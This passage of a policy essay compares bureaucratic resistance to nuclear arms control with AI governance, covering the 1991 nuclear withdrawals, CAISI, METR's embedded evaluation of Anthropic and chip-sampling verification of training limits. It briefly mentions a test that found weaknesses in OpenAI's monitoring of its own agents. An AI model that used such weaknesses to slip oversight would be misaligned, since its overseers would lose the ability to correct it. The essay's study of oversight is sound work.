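| MIRV ban, Johnson, 1968 | Possibly a later ban | Joint Chiefs | Price of support | No ban in the opening proposal | The invasion of Czechoslovakia stopped the talks |
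| MIRV ban, Nixon, 1969–72 | An arms agreement that left MIRVs alone | Pentagon | Unacceptable condition, which the White House kept | SALT I without MIRV limits | Nixon wanted MIRVs |
| SALT II, Ford, 1976 | A compromise on the Backfire and cruise missiles | Defence secretary and Joint Chiefs | Withheld endorsement | No treaty | Brezhnev's refusal, and the Republican primary |
| Test ban, Carter, 1977–80 | A permanent ban | Energy Department, laboratories and Joint Chiefs | Withheld endorsement, price of support | A three-year draft that nobody signed | Carter put SALT II first |
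| SALT II, Carter, 1979 | The signed treaty | Nobody openly, though the Chiefs wanted new weapons | Price of support | No Senate vote | Hostile senators, and the invasion of Afghanistan |
| Test ban, Clinton, 1995–99 | A permanent ban | Laboratory directors, mildly | Price of support | The Senate rejected it | Republican opposition |
| CIA toxin, 1970–75 | Destruction of all stocks | Three CIA scientists | Exemption, which they gave themselves | The toxin survived for five years | Unclear orders |
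| Russian biological weapons, from 1992 | An end to the programme | Probably the military | Hollowing out | Military laboratories stayed closed | Yeltsin may not have insisted |
| Anthropic's limits, 2026 | No limit; Trump banned the supplier that had set one | Pentagon, and the NSA over the ban | Exemption for the NSA | Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business, and the NSA kept Mythos | Trump agreed with the Pentagon |
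| US-China understandings, 2024–26 | Human control of some military decisions, and talks on AI risks | No known opponent | None shown | Little visible effect | Mistrust, and Trump's dislike of guardrails |
| OpenAI's computing pledge, 2023–24 | A fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023 | Senior managers | Hollowing out | OpenAI dissolved the team | Top management had other priorities |
| DeepMind's condition, 2014–25 | No military use of its technology | Probably Google Cloud | Hollowing out | Google dropped its public rule on weapons | Top management came to favour military work |

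### A verdict on each case

Bureaucratic opposition is the best explanation in three cases. Three CIA scientists kept the toxin after Nixon had ordered its destruction, and although the orders were unclear, that was mostly an excuse. Opposition from the Russian military is the most likely reason foreign experts never saw its laboratories, though Yeltsin may not have pressed hard. Carter's test ban is the strongest case among the treaties. He chose to put SALT II ahead of it, but by then the US weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs had weakened the draft and made a Senate fight over it look risky.

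In four more cases, agencies were partly responsible for the outcome. The AEC and the Pentagon delayed Eisenhower's moratorium until 1958, but the U-2 affair did more to prevent a treaty in 1960. The Chiefs slowed Kennedy's concessions, but the Soviet position on inspections was then decisive. Johnson kept quiet about a MIRV ban because he expected the military to resist, but the talks collapsed, so it is unclear what he would have done. After Brezhnev refused to limit the Backfire, the Pentagon pushed Ford towards an offer that Ford expected to fail.

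Bureaucratic opposition explains much less in the other cases. Nixon himself did not want to give up MIRVs. *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter about the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted a deal before the 1972 election and did not care about its details. That claim fits Nixon's boredom with the negotiating options, but not his order to stand firm on MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs supported Carter's SALT II treaty, but it still ran into trouble in the Senate. Clinton's test ban fell too many votes short in the Senate for the laboratories' caution to have decided the outcome.

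Bureaucratic opposition explains only part of what happened in the AI cases. Trump sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic, so no agency defeated the president. The US-China understandings have suffered more from mistrust and a lack of instructions than from any known opponent. At OpenAI, top management turned down the safety team. At Google, the Cloud division made DeepMind's condition expensive to keep, and top management then gave up the company's public rule against weapons.

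### Do presidents control their agencies?

Nixon got the policy he wanted on MIRVs. Krasner (1972) argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* that presidents can usually get the policy they want. A president picks the people who run the agencies, decides whom to listen to, and can move money and tasks between agencies. Officials who disagree with him for long enough lose their jobs. Krasner thought that if an agency seems to be making its own policy, the president has failed to assert control, usually because he does not care enough about the subject.

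Krasner also thought the theory was bad for democracy. Voters can sensibly punish a president only for what he controls, so if a bureaucratic "machine" produced the Vietnam War, nobody is to blame. Leaders might like this account, because they would prefer to be seen "as ineffectual rather than evil". His warning applies to some of the evidence here. Ford later blamed the Pentagon for the failure of SALT II in 1976, but he had appointed Donald Rumsfeld to run it only two months before the January meetings.

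Krasner thought Allison's evidence was weaker than it first appeared. Allison had blamed part of a ten-day delay in photographing the Cuban missiles on a quarrel between the Air Force and the CIA. Krasner pointed out that a flight on 9 October failed because the aircraft's engine flamed out, and that bad weather caused further delay, so the quarrel accounted for five days at most. He also doubted that a more optimistic estimate from the Air Force would have won approval for its air strike, because Robert Kennedy had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and the president had learned at the Bay of Pigs to distrust military estimates. But Krasner admitted that Allison was more convincing about how agencies carry out decisions, and that President Kennedy had struggled to control the Navy even while giving the blockade nearly all his time.

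Bendor and Hammond argue that a president bargains with officials he can dismiss because some of them have allies in Congress who can make trouble for him. Officials can also keep speaking out after they are dismissed. James Schlesinger signed the letter against Clinton's test ban two decades after serving as Carter's energy secretary. And Carter had no direct say over the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, who worked for the University of California.

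Robert Art, another early critic, argued in 1973 that senior officials often share the president's beliefs and so have little to bargain about. In the examples Bendor and Hammond quote from him, the officials who decided to intervene in Korea and the Dominican Republic all agreed on using force, and only one or two principal advisers questioned it over Cuba and Vietnam. MIRVs fit his argument well, since Nixon, Kissinger and the Joint Chiefs all wanted them.

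Art added that when officials disagree, the president can choose the side he prefers. Nixon did so in 1969, when Melvin Laird wanted to give up biological weapons and the Joint Chiefs did not. But that decision didn't need a Senate vote. A split is riskier for a president who needs a treaty ratified, because his opponents can call the unhappy officials as witnesses. Carter's adviser Jerry Rafshoon warned him of this risk with the test ban.

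### A theory that fits almost anything

Bendor and Hammond's main complaint about Allison's Model III, his account of bargaining among officials, is that it includes too many factors. It allows for jobs, personalities, old debts, misunderstandings and missed deadlines, so it is compatible with almost any outcome. For example, Robert McNamara took a milder line in the missile crisis than the officers under him. This seems to contradict the saying that where you stand depends on where you sit, but the model also lets personality outweigh an official's job, so it is hard to say whether McNamara counts against it.

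The cases of the weapons laboratories and OpenAI suggest a simpler account of bureaucratic opposition that fits them better. It concentrates on formal authority, expertise and political support outside the executive branch. The weapons laboratories had little authority over Carter, but they had expertise and senators who would listen to them. OpenAI's managers also had expertise, but Altman had authority over them and could overrule them without a legislature's consent.

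Rosati (1981), in *Developing a Systematic Decision-Making Framework*, tested the theory on SALT I under both Johnson and Nixon. He chose an arms control case because the theory's supporters had relied mainly on defence policy, and he left out the claim that an official's job determines his position, to give the theory its best chance, but it still did poorly. He concluded that the bargaining it describes is much less common in the executive branch than people assume, and that agencies do not always compromise even when many take part. The theory also did not account for who the participants were or what situation they faced.

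Nixon kept the agencies at a distance, so a theory about bargaining among them was always likely to explain his half of SALT I poorly. It fits Johnson's half better. Rosati cites the belief of John Newhouse, who wrote an early history of the talks, that the Chiefs accepted Johnson's opening proposal only because it left out both a MIRV ban and a limit on missile defences. If so, the Chiefs had secured both omissions before the Soviets saw an offer.

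Newhouse's account may be biased. He had been a colleague at the Brookings Institution of Morton Halperin, who ran the group that prepared Johnson's proposal and later wrote one of the theory's main books. Gray (1976), in *Détente, Arms Control and Strategy*, called Newhouse's approving prose about Halperin "almost lyrical" and warned readers to be sceptical of unsourced leaks about SALT. Declassified minutes have since replaced the leaks as the source for Ford's 1976 meetings, which is one reason to trust the verdict on Ford more than the one on Johnson.

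### When leaders are too busy to watch

Krasner's concession about attention suggests a compromise view, that agencies have more influence when the leader is focused on other issues. Rosati mentions an example from 1971, when Nixon and Kissinger dominated foreign policy but left the American response to an insurgency in Sri Lanka mostly to one State Department bureau.

In *Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation*, Malis and Thrall (2025) tested the idea on thousands of agreements. They argue that American diplomats usually want more agreements with the countries where they serve, both out of conviction and because agreements help their careers. For example, in the late 1960s Michael Ely, an economic officer in Algeria who could get no clear instructions from Washington, negotiated a $28 million commodities deal on his own initiative. The deal fell through when Algeria seized an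 American's farm, which drew Washington's attention to the country.

The study measures what embassies could do by the number of officers at each post and their years of experience, using State Department directories that list senior staff. It combines these measures with a record of more than 5,000 executive agreements from 1989 to 2016, which bind the United States without a Senate vote. The main sample has 6,718 observations, each for one of 165 countries in a six-month period.

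Presidents spend less time on foreign policy when they are running for re-election. Malis and Thrall therefore compared the second halves of 1992, 1996, 2004 and 2012 with all other periods, asking whether a well-staffed embassy made more difference during a campaign. In simplified form, they estimated

agreements = β × capacity + δ × (capacity × campaign) + other factors

where "campaign" is 1 in those four periods and 0 otherwise. The other factors include averages for each country and each half-year. The number of interest is δ, the extra effect of capacity while the president is distracted.

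The average country signed 0.52 agreements with the United States every six months. During a campaign, seven additional officers were associated with about 0.18 more agreements than seven additional officers were at other times. An extra 3.6 years of average service was associated with about 0.14 more, and an extra 1.25 years in the region with about 0.08 more. Time in the current post made no clear difference. Having a specialist from another agency, such as an aviation or health attaché, raised the chance of an agreement in that field by 1 to 1.3 percentage points more during a campaign than at other times. The average chance was under 5 percent.

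Malis and Thrall found that the effect came from fields such as defence, science and law enforcement, and hardly at all from trade, tax and other economic subjects. This suggests that presidents weren't simply seeking agreements to show to voters, since economic agreements should appeal to voters more. They also found no similar effect when a president was about to leave office for good. He would then have the most reason to hurry, so this suggests that the effect doesn't come from presidents rushing to finish agreements before a possible defeat.

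Big countries host big embassies and sign more agreements anyway, so the method works only if such differences between countries do not affect agreements more during campaigns than at other times. Five of the 44 checks of this assumption found a difference, while chance would produce about two. The study also covers only four campaigns, and anything else unusual about those months that favoured large embassies would look like an effect of presidential distraction.

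The larger limit is that most of the agreements were routine, such as those on military purchasing or training. Embassy staff signed only 48 percent of the 1,393 agreements whose signatories Malis and Thrall could identify. The diplomats also wanted agreements. The results are decent evidence that distracted leaders give their agents more freedom, but not that a hostile agency uses this freedom to stop an arms treaty.

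Distraction among senior officials is a good explanation for why the CIA still had the toxin, since none of them checked the storeroom for five years. It doesn't explain the treaty disputes well, because Ford sat through long meetings on SALT II in January and February 1976, during an election campaign.

A leader can also pay close attention to an issue without understanding it. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes Nixon as in charge at interagency meetings on SALT but sometimes "befuddled" by the substance when he was alone with Kissinger. Carter annotated drafts of his test ban policy but could not judge whether old warheads needed testing. Close attention gives a leader a better chance of getting an order carried out, but it helps less when he depends on an agency for facts or needs it to speak for him in the Senate.

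### The trouble with studying failures

Most of these cases are included because an agreement failed or lost much of its effect, which makes opposition look more powerful than it may be. Suppose that 30 of 100 proposed limits failed, and that an agency had opposed 24 of those 30. Whether opposition made failure more likely depends on how many of the other 70 proposals agencies also opposed. If agencies opposed 60 proposals in all, opposed ones failed 40 percent of the time and the others 15 percent. If they opposed 80 in all, both kinds failed 30 percent of the time, and opposition made no difference. Studying only the failures would not distinguish these two situations, because agencies opposed 24 of the 30 in both.

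The successes in the record are therefore valuable evidence. The Senate easily approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the ABM Treaty despite the military's earlier objections, and the Army destroyed its biological weapons although the Joint Chiefs had wanted to keep the ability to use them. Opposition to the two treaties led to more concessions but defeated neither. The thousands of agreements that Malis and Thrall studied also include many that officials themselves promoted, and few people write histories of those.

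The historical record also tends to understate bureaucratic opposition, because an agency that blocks an idea early enough leaves no failed agreement to study. In February 1976 a State Department option disappeared from President Ford's list because the military did not support it, and historians know this only because Kissinger complained in front of a note-taker. Leaders also drop ideas that they expect their agencies to fight, as President Johnson may have done with MIRVs.

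There is also more evidence from the country that opened its archives. Miller suspected that domestic politics held back arms control in the Soviet Union as much as in the United States, but he wrote about the American side because so little was known about the Soviet one. The AI cases are similarly skewed towards disputes that became public. Outsiders learned about OpenAI's computing pledge because people resigned over it. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 are a useful counterexample, because no team is known to have resisted them.

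### When an agency is right to object

An agency may resist because it has noticed something the leader missed. Bendor and Hammond think Allison was too pessimistic about organisations, which can assign specialists to many parts of a problem at once and so know more than any president could.

Some of the objections in these cases were sound. In 1970 American officials were right to distrust the Soviet offer on MIRVs, which they could not have verified. Anyone who doubted in 1972 that the Soviet Union would obey a biological weapons convention without inspectors was also right. That doesn't mean the United States should have kept such weapons, since it could still deter an attack with nuclear ones. In 1976 Admiral Holloway reasonably objected that the exchange of bombers for ships looked one-sided.

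Bendor and Hammond's distinction between goals and beliefs helps sort such objections. Officials who share a goal but disagree about the facts can try to persuade one another, while officials with different goals have to bargain. So it helps to ask what evidence or terms would satisfy the agency. Better seismometers could reduce the Chiefs' fear of small, undetected Soviet tests, but not their belief that the United States needed to keep testing to stay ahead.

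The motive behind an objection doesn't determine whether it is correct. The Air Force's 1958 earthquake estimate was sincere but wrong. Jared Kaplan's objection to perplexity is correct even if it also suits Anthropic.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear cases most resemble the AI ones when a single organisation both uses a technology and judges its risks, as the weapons laboratories did with warheads. The NSA wants models that can break into foreign networks, and the national security agencies now help design the government's test of such models. A president cannot check the NSA's claim that it needs Mythos, just as Carter could not check a warhead.

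But private companies own the frontier models. In 1958 Eisenhower could stop American nuclear testing by announcing it, because the government owned the weapons and paid for the laboratories. A president who wanted to stop a training run would have to persuade the company or find a law that let him force it to stop. One advantage of competition between companies is that no single organisation controls the facts. Carter's outside advisers on warheads were mostly veterans of the same laboratories, whereas Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks of OpenAI's proposal on perplexity.

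Opponents are harder to win over when an agreement threatens commercial revenue. Kennedy could offer the laboratories a busy underground test programme in return for giving up atmospheric tests, and Congress paid for it. An AI company that accepts a strict limit may lose customers to a rival that does not, and the cost could grow every year, as it did with DeepMind's condition.

AI also changes faster than missiles did. The United States took about two years to finish the MIRV tests that a ban would have stopped, but a company can train a new model in months. An agency that dislikes a limit may therefore only have to ask for another study to block it. In this respect, the MIRV talks are a closer parallel than the test bans, which presidents could take up again years later because underground testing continued.

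AI also has no settled home in the US government. The AEC was the recognized voice for nuclear testing, but CAISI, the NSA, the Energy Department and a White House cyber office all have claims on AI. Drezner (2000), in *Ideas, bureaucratic politics, and the crafting of foreign policy*, argues that agencies founded to promote an idea face a trade-off between surviving and thriving, and that insulation from the rest of the bureaucracy helps them survive. CAISI, which lost a director after four days, has had little insulation. Splitting responsibility among agencies may leave none strong enough to veto an agreement, but it can also make an agreement impossible for any of them to carry out.

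The biggest difference between the nuclear treaties and the AI understandings with China is that the understandings never go to a Senate vote. The military's best-documented way of influencing the treaties was to withhold its endorsement. Without a vote, agencies can still ignore an order, delay it or obtain an exemption, but their ability to do so depends much more on whether the leader is watching. The CIA's storeroom is therefore a better guide to the Shenzhen commitment than the Senate hearings of 1963. If the United States and China negotiate a binding AI treaty, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies will again be able to raise their doubts with the Senate.

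## How leaders have overcome opposition, and what could work for AI

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its warships. He had asked his advisers for ideas only about three weeks earlier. The Pentagon carried out this cut, although it had recently turned down a smaller one.

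### Three weeks in September

In August 1991 hard-line communists tried and failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Bush's advisers worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet warheads if the country broke up. START I, the agreement on long-range weapons signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate, so another treaty might have come too late. Bush wanted steps the United States could take by itself.

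A few officials from the defence secretary's office, the Joint Staff and the National Security Council drafted the plan. They skipped the usual round of interagency papers, so opponents had little time to organise. Susan Koch, a former US arms control official, recounts in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Moscow and close allies heard about the plan only hours before the speech, and only at the most senior level. Bush asked for their reactions, but too late for detailed consultation.

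General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoirs that he had already proposed getting rid of nuclear artillery, which he thought was expensive and out of date. The service chiefs objected, partly because artillery officers valued the prestige of having nuclear shells. Defence secretary Dick Cheney's civilian policy staff also attacked the idea, and Cheney rejected it. Powell had also ordered a study of using tactical nuclear weapons against Iraqi troops before the Gulf War. The study found that damaging a single division would take a considerable number of these weapons, which convinced him that they were impractical.

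The resistance faded once the president asked for cuts. Cheney distrusted arms control talks, but this plan required hardly any. Powell also had more authority than his predecessors because a 1986 law had made the chairman the president's principal military adviser. He could recommend the cuts in his own name, whereas in 1963 General Taylor had brought Kennedy the chiefs' collective objections.

The United States began dismantling about 2,150 ground-based weapons, including 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance missile warheads. It removed about 500 more from ships, submarines and naval aircraft, and decided to destroy around 900 nuclear depth bombs. Bush also took bombers off alert and cancelled plans to move long-range missiles around by rail and road.

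Gorbachev telephoned Bush on 5 October with his reply. He promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of short-range missiles, and to take tactical weapons off Soviet ships. The National Security Archive (2016) notes that Bush had taken up proposals Gorbachev made years earlier, which helps explain the quick answer. According to a CIA paper from November 1991, excerpted by the Center for History and New Media, carrying out the pledges would destroy almost 75 percent of Soviet tactical warheads. The agency doubted that Gorbachev could do it. He resigned in December, and Boris Yeltsin renewed the promises the following month.

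### Weapons the services could spare

The services gave up little that they still needed. The Army's shells had such short ranges that most of their likely targets were in Germany, which had reunited in 1990, or in countries leaving the Soviet bloc. Bush had cancelled the successor to the Lance missile in May 1990. Nuclear weapons on ships took up space, needed guards and trained crews, and caused trouble with foreign ports. Some of the civilians in charge didn't want them either. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* reports that Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had been arguing for a ban on ship-launched cruise missiles since the mid-1980s.

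Bush's choice of which weapons to leave out supports this explanation. Gorbachev proposed that both sides store the nuclear bombs for their front-line aircraft. The United States did not accept, though NATO later cut its bombs by about half. Bush also proposed banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest, but not on submarines, where the United States was. That proposal needed Soviet agreement and became the START II treaty, which never took effect.

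The 1991 withdrawals suggest that a president can overcome moderate resistance from the military if the country's top officer agrees with him and opponents have little time. The chiefs had defended nuclear artillery when only Powell wanted to scrap it. The withdrawals are only weak evidence that a president can make the military give up weapons it values.

Neither side could verify the other's cuts. Outside estimates of the Soviet tactical stockpile in 1991 ranged from about 15,000 to more than 21,000 warheads, a gap larger than the whole American withdrawal, so nobody could confirm that three-quarters of them were gone. In 2004 an American official said Russia had not fully kept its promises about its ground forces.

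Bush could accept this because his cuts made sense even if the Soviets cheated. Some limits on AI are similar. A government that keeps AI from launching nuclear weapons makes itself safer whatever its rival does, and a company that trains risky models without internet access protects itself first. But a country that stops training more capable models could fall behind one that continues in secret. The 1991 approach would suit the first kind of limit but would be dangerous for a limit on training more capable models.

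### Secret channels

Kissinger's private talks with Dobrynin produced the May 1971 deal that led to SALT I, and Bush's drafting group worked almost as secretly. Secrecy prevents an agency from leaking or amending a proposal before the leader has decided. It also excludes the people who might notice a mistake. In the 1971 talks Kissinger treated limits on submarine missiles as optional, and the American delegation then spent months getting them back into the agreement.

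A private channel between the White House and Xi's office could produce a simple order on AI that the leaders could issue themselves, such as an instruction to both militaries to keep software from starting an attack. A private channel would work badly for a limit on AI training, because somebody would have to decide how to measure the training, and the companies that own the models would hear about the limit only after the leaders had agreed. The NSA or the Joint Chiefs might then tell Congress that they had never seen the terms. If the limit needed a treaty, their complaint could lose it votes in the Senate.

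### Paying for support

A president can win an agency's support by offering it money or new programmes, as Kennedy did with the four safeguards of 1963. But these concessions could restore the activity the agreement was supposed to stop.

An AI treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and the Joint Chiefs, the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies would all testify. A president could limit military use on his own, but he would still want those officials to carry out the limits willingly. AI companies have no vote, but they hold most of the information that a government would need to enforce a limit on training. None of these organisations has said publicly what it would want in return for its support, so the demands in the table are guesses based on what each one does and what it has wanted in the past.

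| Whose support | Demand a leader could grant | Demand that would defeat the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and defence secretary, on training | Money for defence against AI-assisted attacks | Permission for the military to train frontier models of its own |
| NSA, on training | Money to search for secret foreign data centres | An exemption for classified training |
| Energy Department laboratories, on training | Computers and staff for testing models | Freedom to train above the limit on those computers |
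| AI companies, on training | Legal protection for talks with one another, and the same limit for rivals | A limit on pretraining alone |
| Armed services, on military use | An exception for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles | Power to waive human approval whenever a commander calls the need urgent |

Paying the NSA to look for hidden data centres is probably the best of these bargains, because it would give the agency a reason to want the agreement. But the new budget would depend on suspicion of China, so the NSA would also have an incentive to overstate the evidence of cheating.

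The leader also has to make sure the agency delivers its side. Carter kept shortening his test ban but never won the Energy Department's full support. Before asking Congress for the money, a president could insist that the agency head endorse the final text in writing.

### Bringing agencies in early

Early consultation worked for Nixon's ban on biological weapons because his defence secretary, Laird, also wanted it. Ford consulted his agencies repeatedly in 1976, but they talked him out of a compromise.

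The difference suggests that, for AI, the president should decide whether to comply with an agreement and consult agencies early about how to comply. Trump could give the Pentagon 60 days to write an order that carries out the Shenzhen commitment. The Pentagon would have to define a "major military operation" and specify who must approve targets and how much time that person should get to examine each one. Officers know which rules would fail in combat, so their advice would probably improve the order. But they would also have an interest in defining "major" so narrowly that little changed, so the president could ask a second group, perhaps retired commanders, to review the draft.

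The president could then publish the order and have each office certify that it had complied, as James Leonard suggested after the CIA toxin affair. If a certificate proved false, there would at least be a record of who had signed it.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Kennedy wanted a permanent source of advice on arms control, independent of the organisations that built and used the weapons. In September 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Its director was to be the principal adviser on the subject to the president and the secretary of state. The agency employed its own scientists and lawyers and helped negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and SALT I.

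Its technical work, such as its early warning about Soviet MIRVs, was often good. But it had only a few hundred employees and, unlike the Pentagon, no bases or large contracts to win it support in Congress. It also lost about a third of its budget in the clear-out after SALT I.

The president could also change the agency's position by appointing a new director. The agency existed to argue for arms control inside the government, but in January 1983 Ronald Reagan dismissed its director, Eugene Rostow, and replaced him with Kenneth Adelman, who was sceptical of arms control treaties. The Senate confirmed Adelman by 57 votes to 42.

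In 1997 President Clinton wanted the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, could hold up the vote. Helms had long wanted to abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. That April Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department, and the Senate approved the convention within days. The timing strongly suggests a trade. The merger took effect on 1 April 1999.

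CAISI is the nearest thing to such an agency for AI, although it can only make recommendations. Congress could give it a legal right to advise the president directly, its own computers, and staff cleared to see the NSA's hacking tests. A president who was told that Mythos was indispensable could then ask CAISI whether a weaker model would do the job. This would add another office to a field where several already compete. Legal status alone would not protect CAISI, since the arms control agency had it for 38 years and was still abolished. CAISI would be safer if it also did something that powerful people needed, such as testing models for banks and power companies.

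### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside inspectors do not depend on a president or chief executive for their jobs. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments and would report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place inside banks.

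Anthropic started with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

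OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with four groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported in October that both companies had sought significant power over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

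METR's largest study so far shows how much that power matters. Between August and October, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

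In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions but could not reveal what was missing. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give a British parliamentary committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

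Greater access can therefore lead to a more heavily censored report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had weaker rights when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), since Anthropic could have blocked the review entirely. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had read only its internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal.

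The access still produced information that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found the company considered a factor of two plausible in the private version. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In a separate review of the risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by the company would have had little reason to publish that concern.

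Critics doubt that METR can do more. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the most serious because METR, though funded by donations rather than by the companies, needs their permission to enter, whereas a bank cannot make its supervisors leave.

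Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor checks claims against a standard, and AI companies do not yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of a model. Evaluators therefore have to rely on judgement, which readers cannot check if the evidence is secret. Her objection applies less to simple commitments, because an evaluator with the right access could tell whether a company had stopped a training run or given a safety team the chips it was promised. Such an evaluator at OpenAI in 2023 could have asked for the quarterly budgets.

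Evaluators can also help a chief executive. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week test in which a METR employee and an outside researcher found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A manager running that system might have preferred to fix the weaknesses quietly or not look for them.

The companies could strengthen the arrangement without publishing their secrets. They could sign contracts that they cannot cancel after a bad report, and a government office, perhaps CAISI or the UK's AI Security Institute, could read the redacted evidence and judge whether each deletion was justified. The companies refuse such a review because the office's staff would then hold secrets that a rival would want.

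### Keeping secrets from inspectors

Security agencies would make the same objection to foreign inspectors, with more force. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring good enough to catch cheating often reveals enough to help an enemy. For AI, the NSA could say that Chinese inspectors in an American data centre might copy a model, learn which foreign networks the agency was attacking or plant a device in the chips. China's security services could raise the same concerns about American inspectors.

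Attackers target even friendly inspectors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models from it in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. To limit the damage from any one leak, METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and uses codenames for unreleased models. An intelligence agency would want much stronger protection.

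One answer is to collect less. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could examine later. They would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country owns a million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors pick 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one took part is

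1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This assumes that the records are intact and that inspectors know about all million chips. Inspectors would miss undeclared chips in a secret data centre, so the intelligence agencies would still have to look for those.

Inspections could also be designed to reveal only whether a country's training records were true. The country would first hand over a digital fingerprint of the records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The inspectors would pick a random part of the training run, and a computer that both countries had built and examined would repeat that part inside the data centre and report only whether the result matched the records. The model and the data would never leave the building. Different chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so the two sides would have to agree on what counted as a match. Each would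 also worry that the other had tampered with the computer. No rival governments are known to have used such a system, and building one that both trusted could take years.

The NSA might still refuse to let inspectors into its own data centres. Exempting them completely would defeat a training limit, but exempting them up to a size cap might not. If a frontier run needs 100,000 chips for 100 days, an agency with 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, or more than five years. The agency could keep using existing models in secret, while inspectors counted chips from outside or measured the building's electricity supply. The cap would have to cover all secret sites together, since twenty sites of this size could otherwise share the work and finish in 100 days. It would also have to fall if better methods let agencies train the same model with fewer chips.

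None of this helps much with a limit on military use. A weapon's software contains real secrets, and an army could change it within hours of an inspection without the inspector knowing. Officers could keep sealed records of who approved each strike and show a few to the other side after a war, but few armies would agree to that. For now, each country would depend mainly on its own inspectors general and legislators to find out whether its military had obeyed the limit. In the United States, the Armed Services Committees could ask to see the approval records in secret, although the Pentagon would still decide what those records contained.
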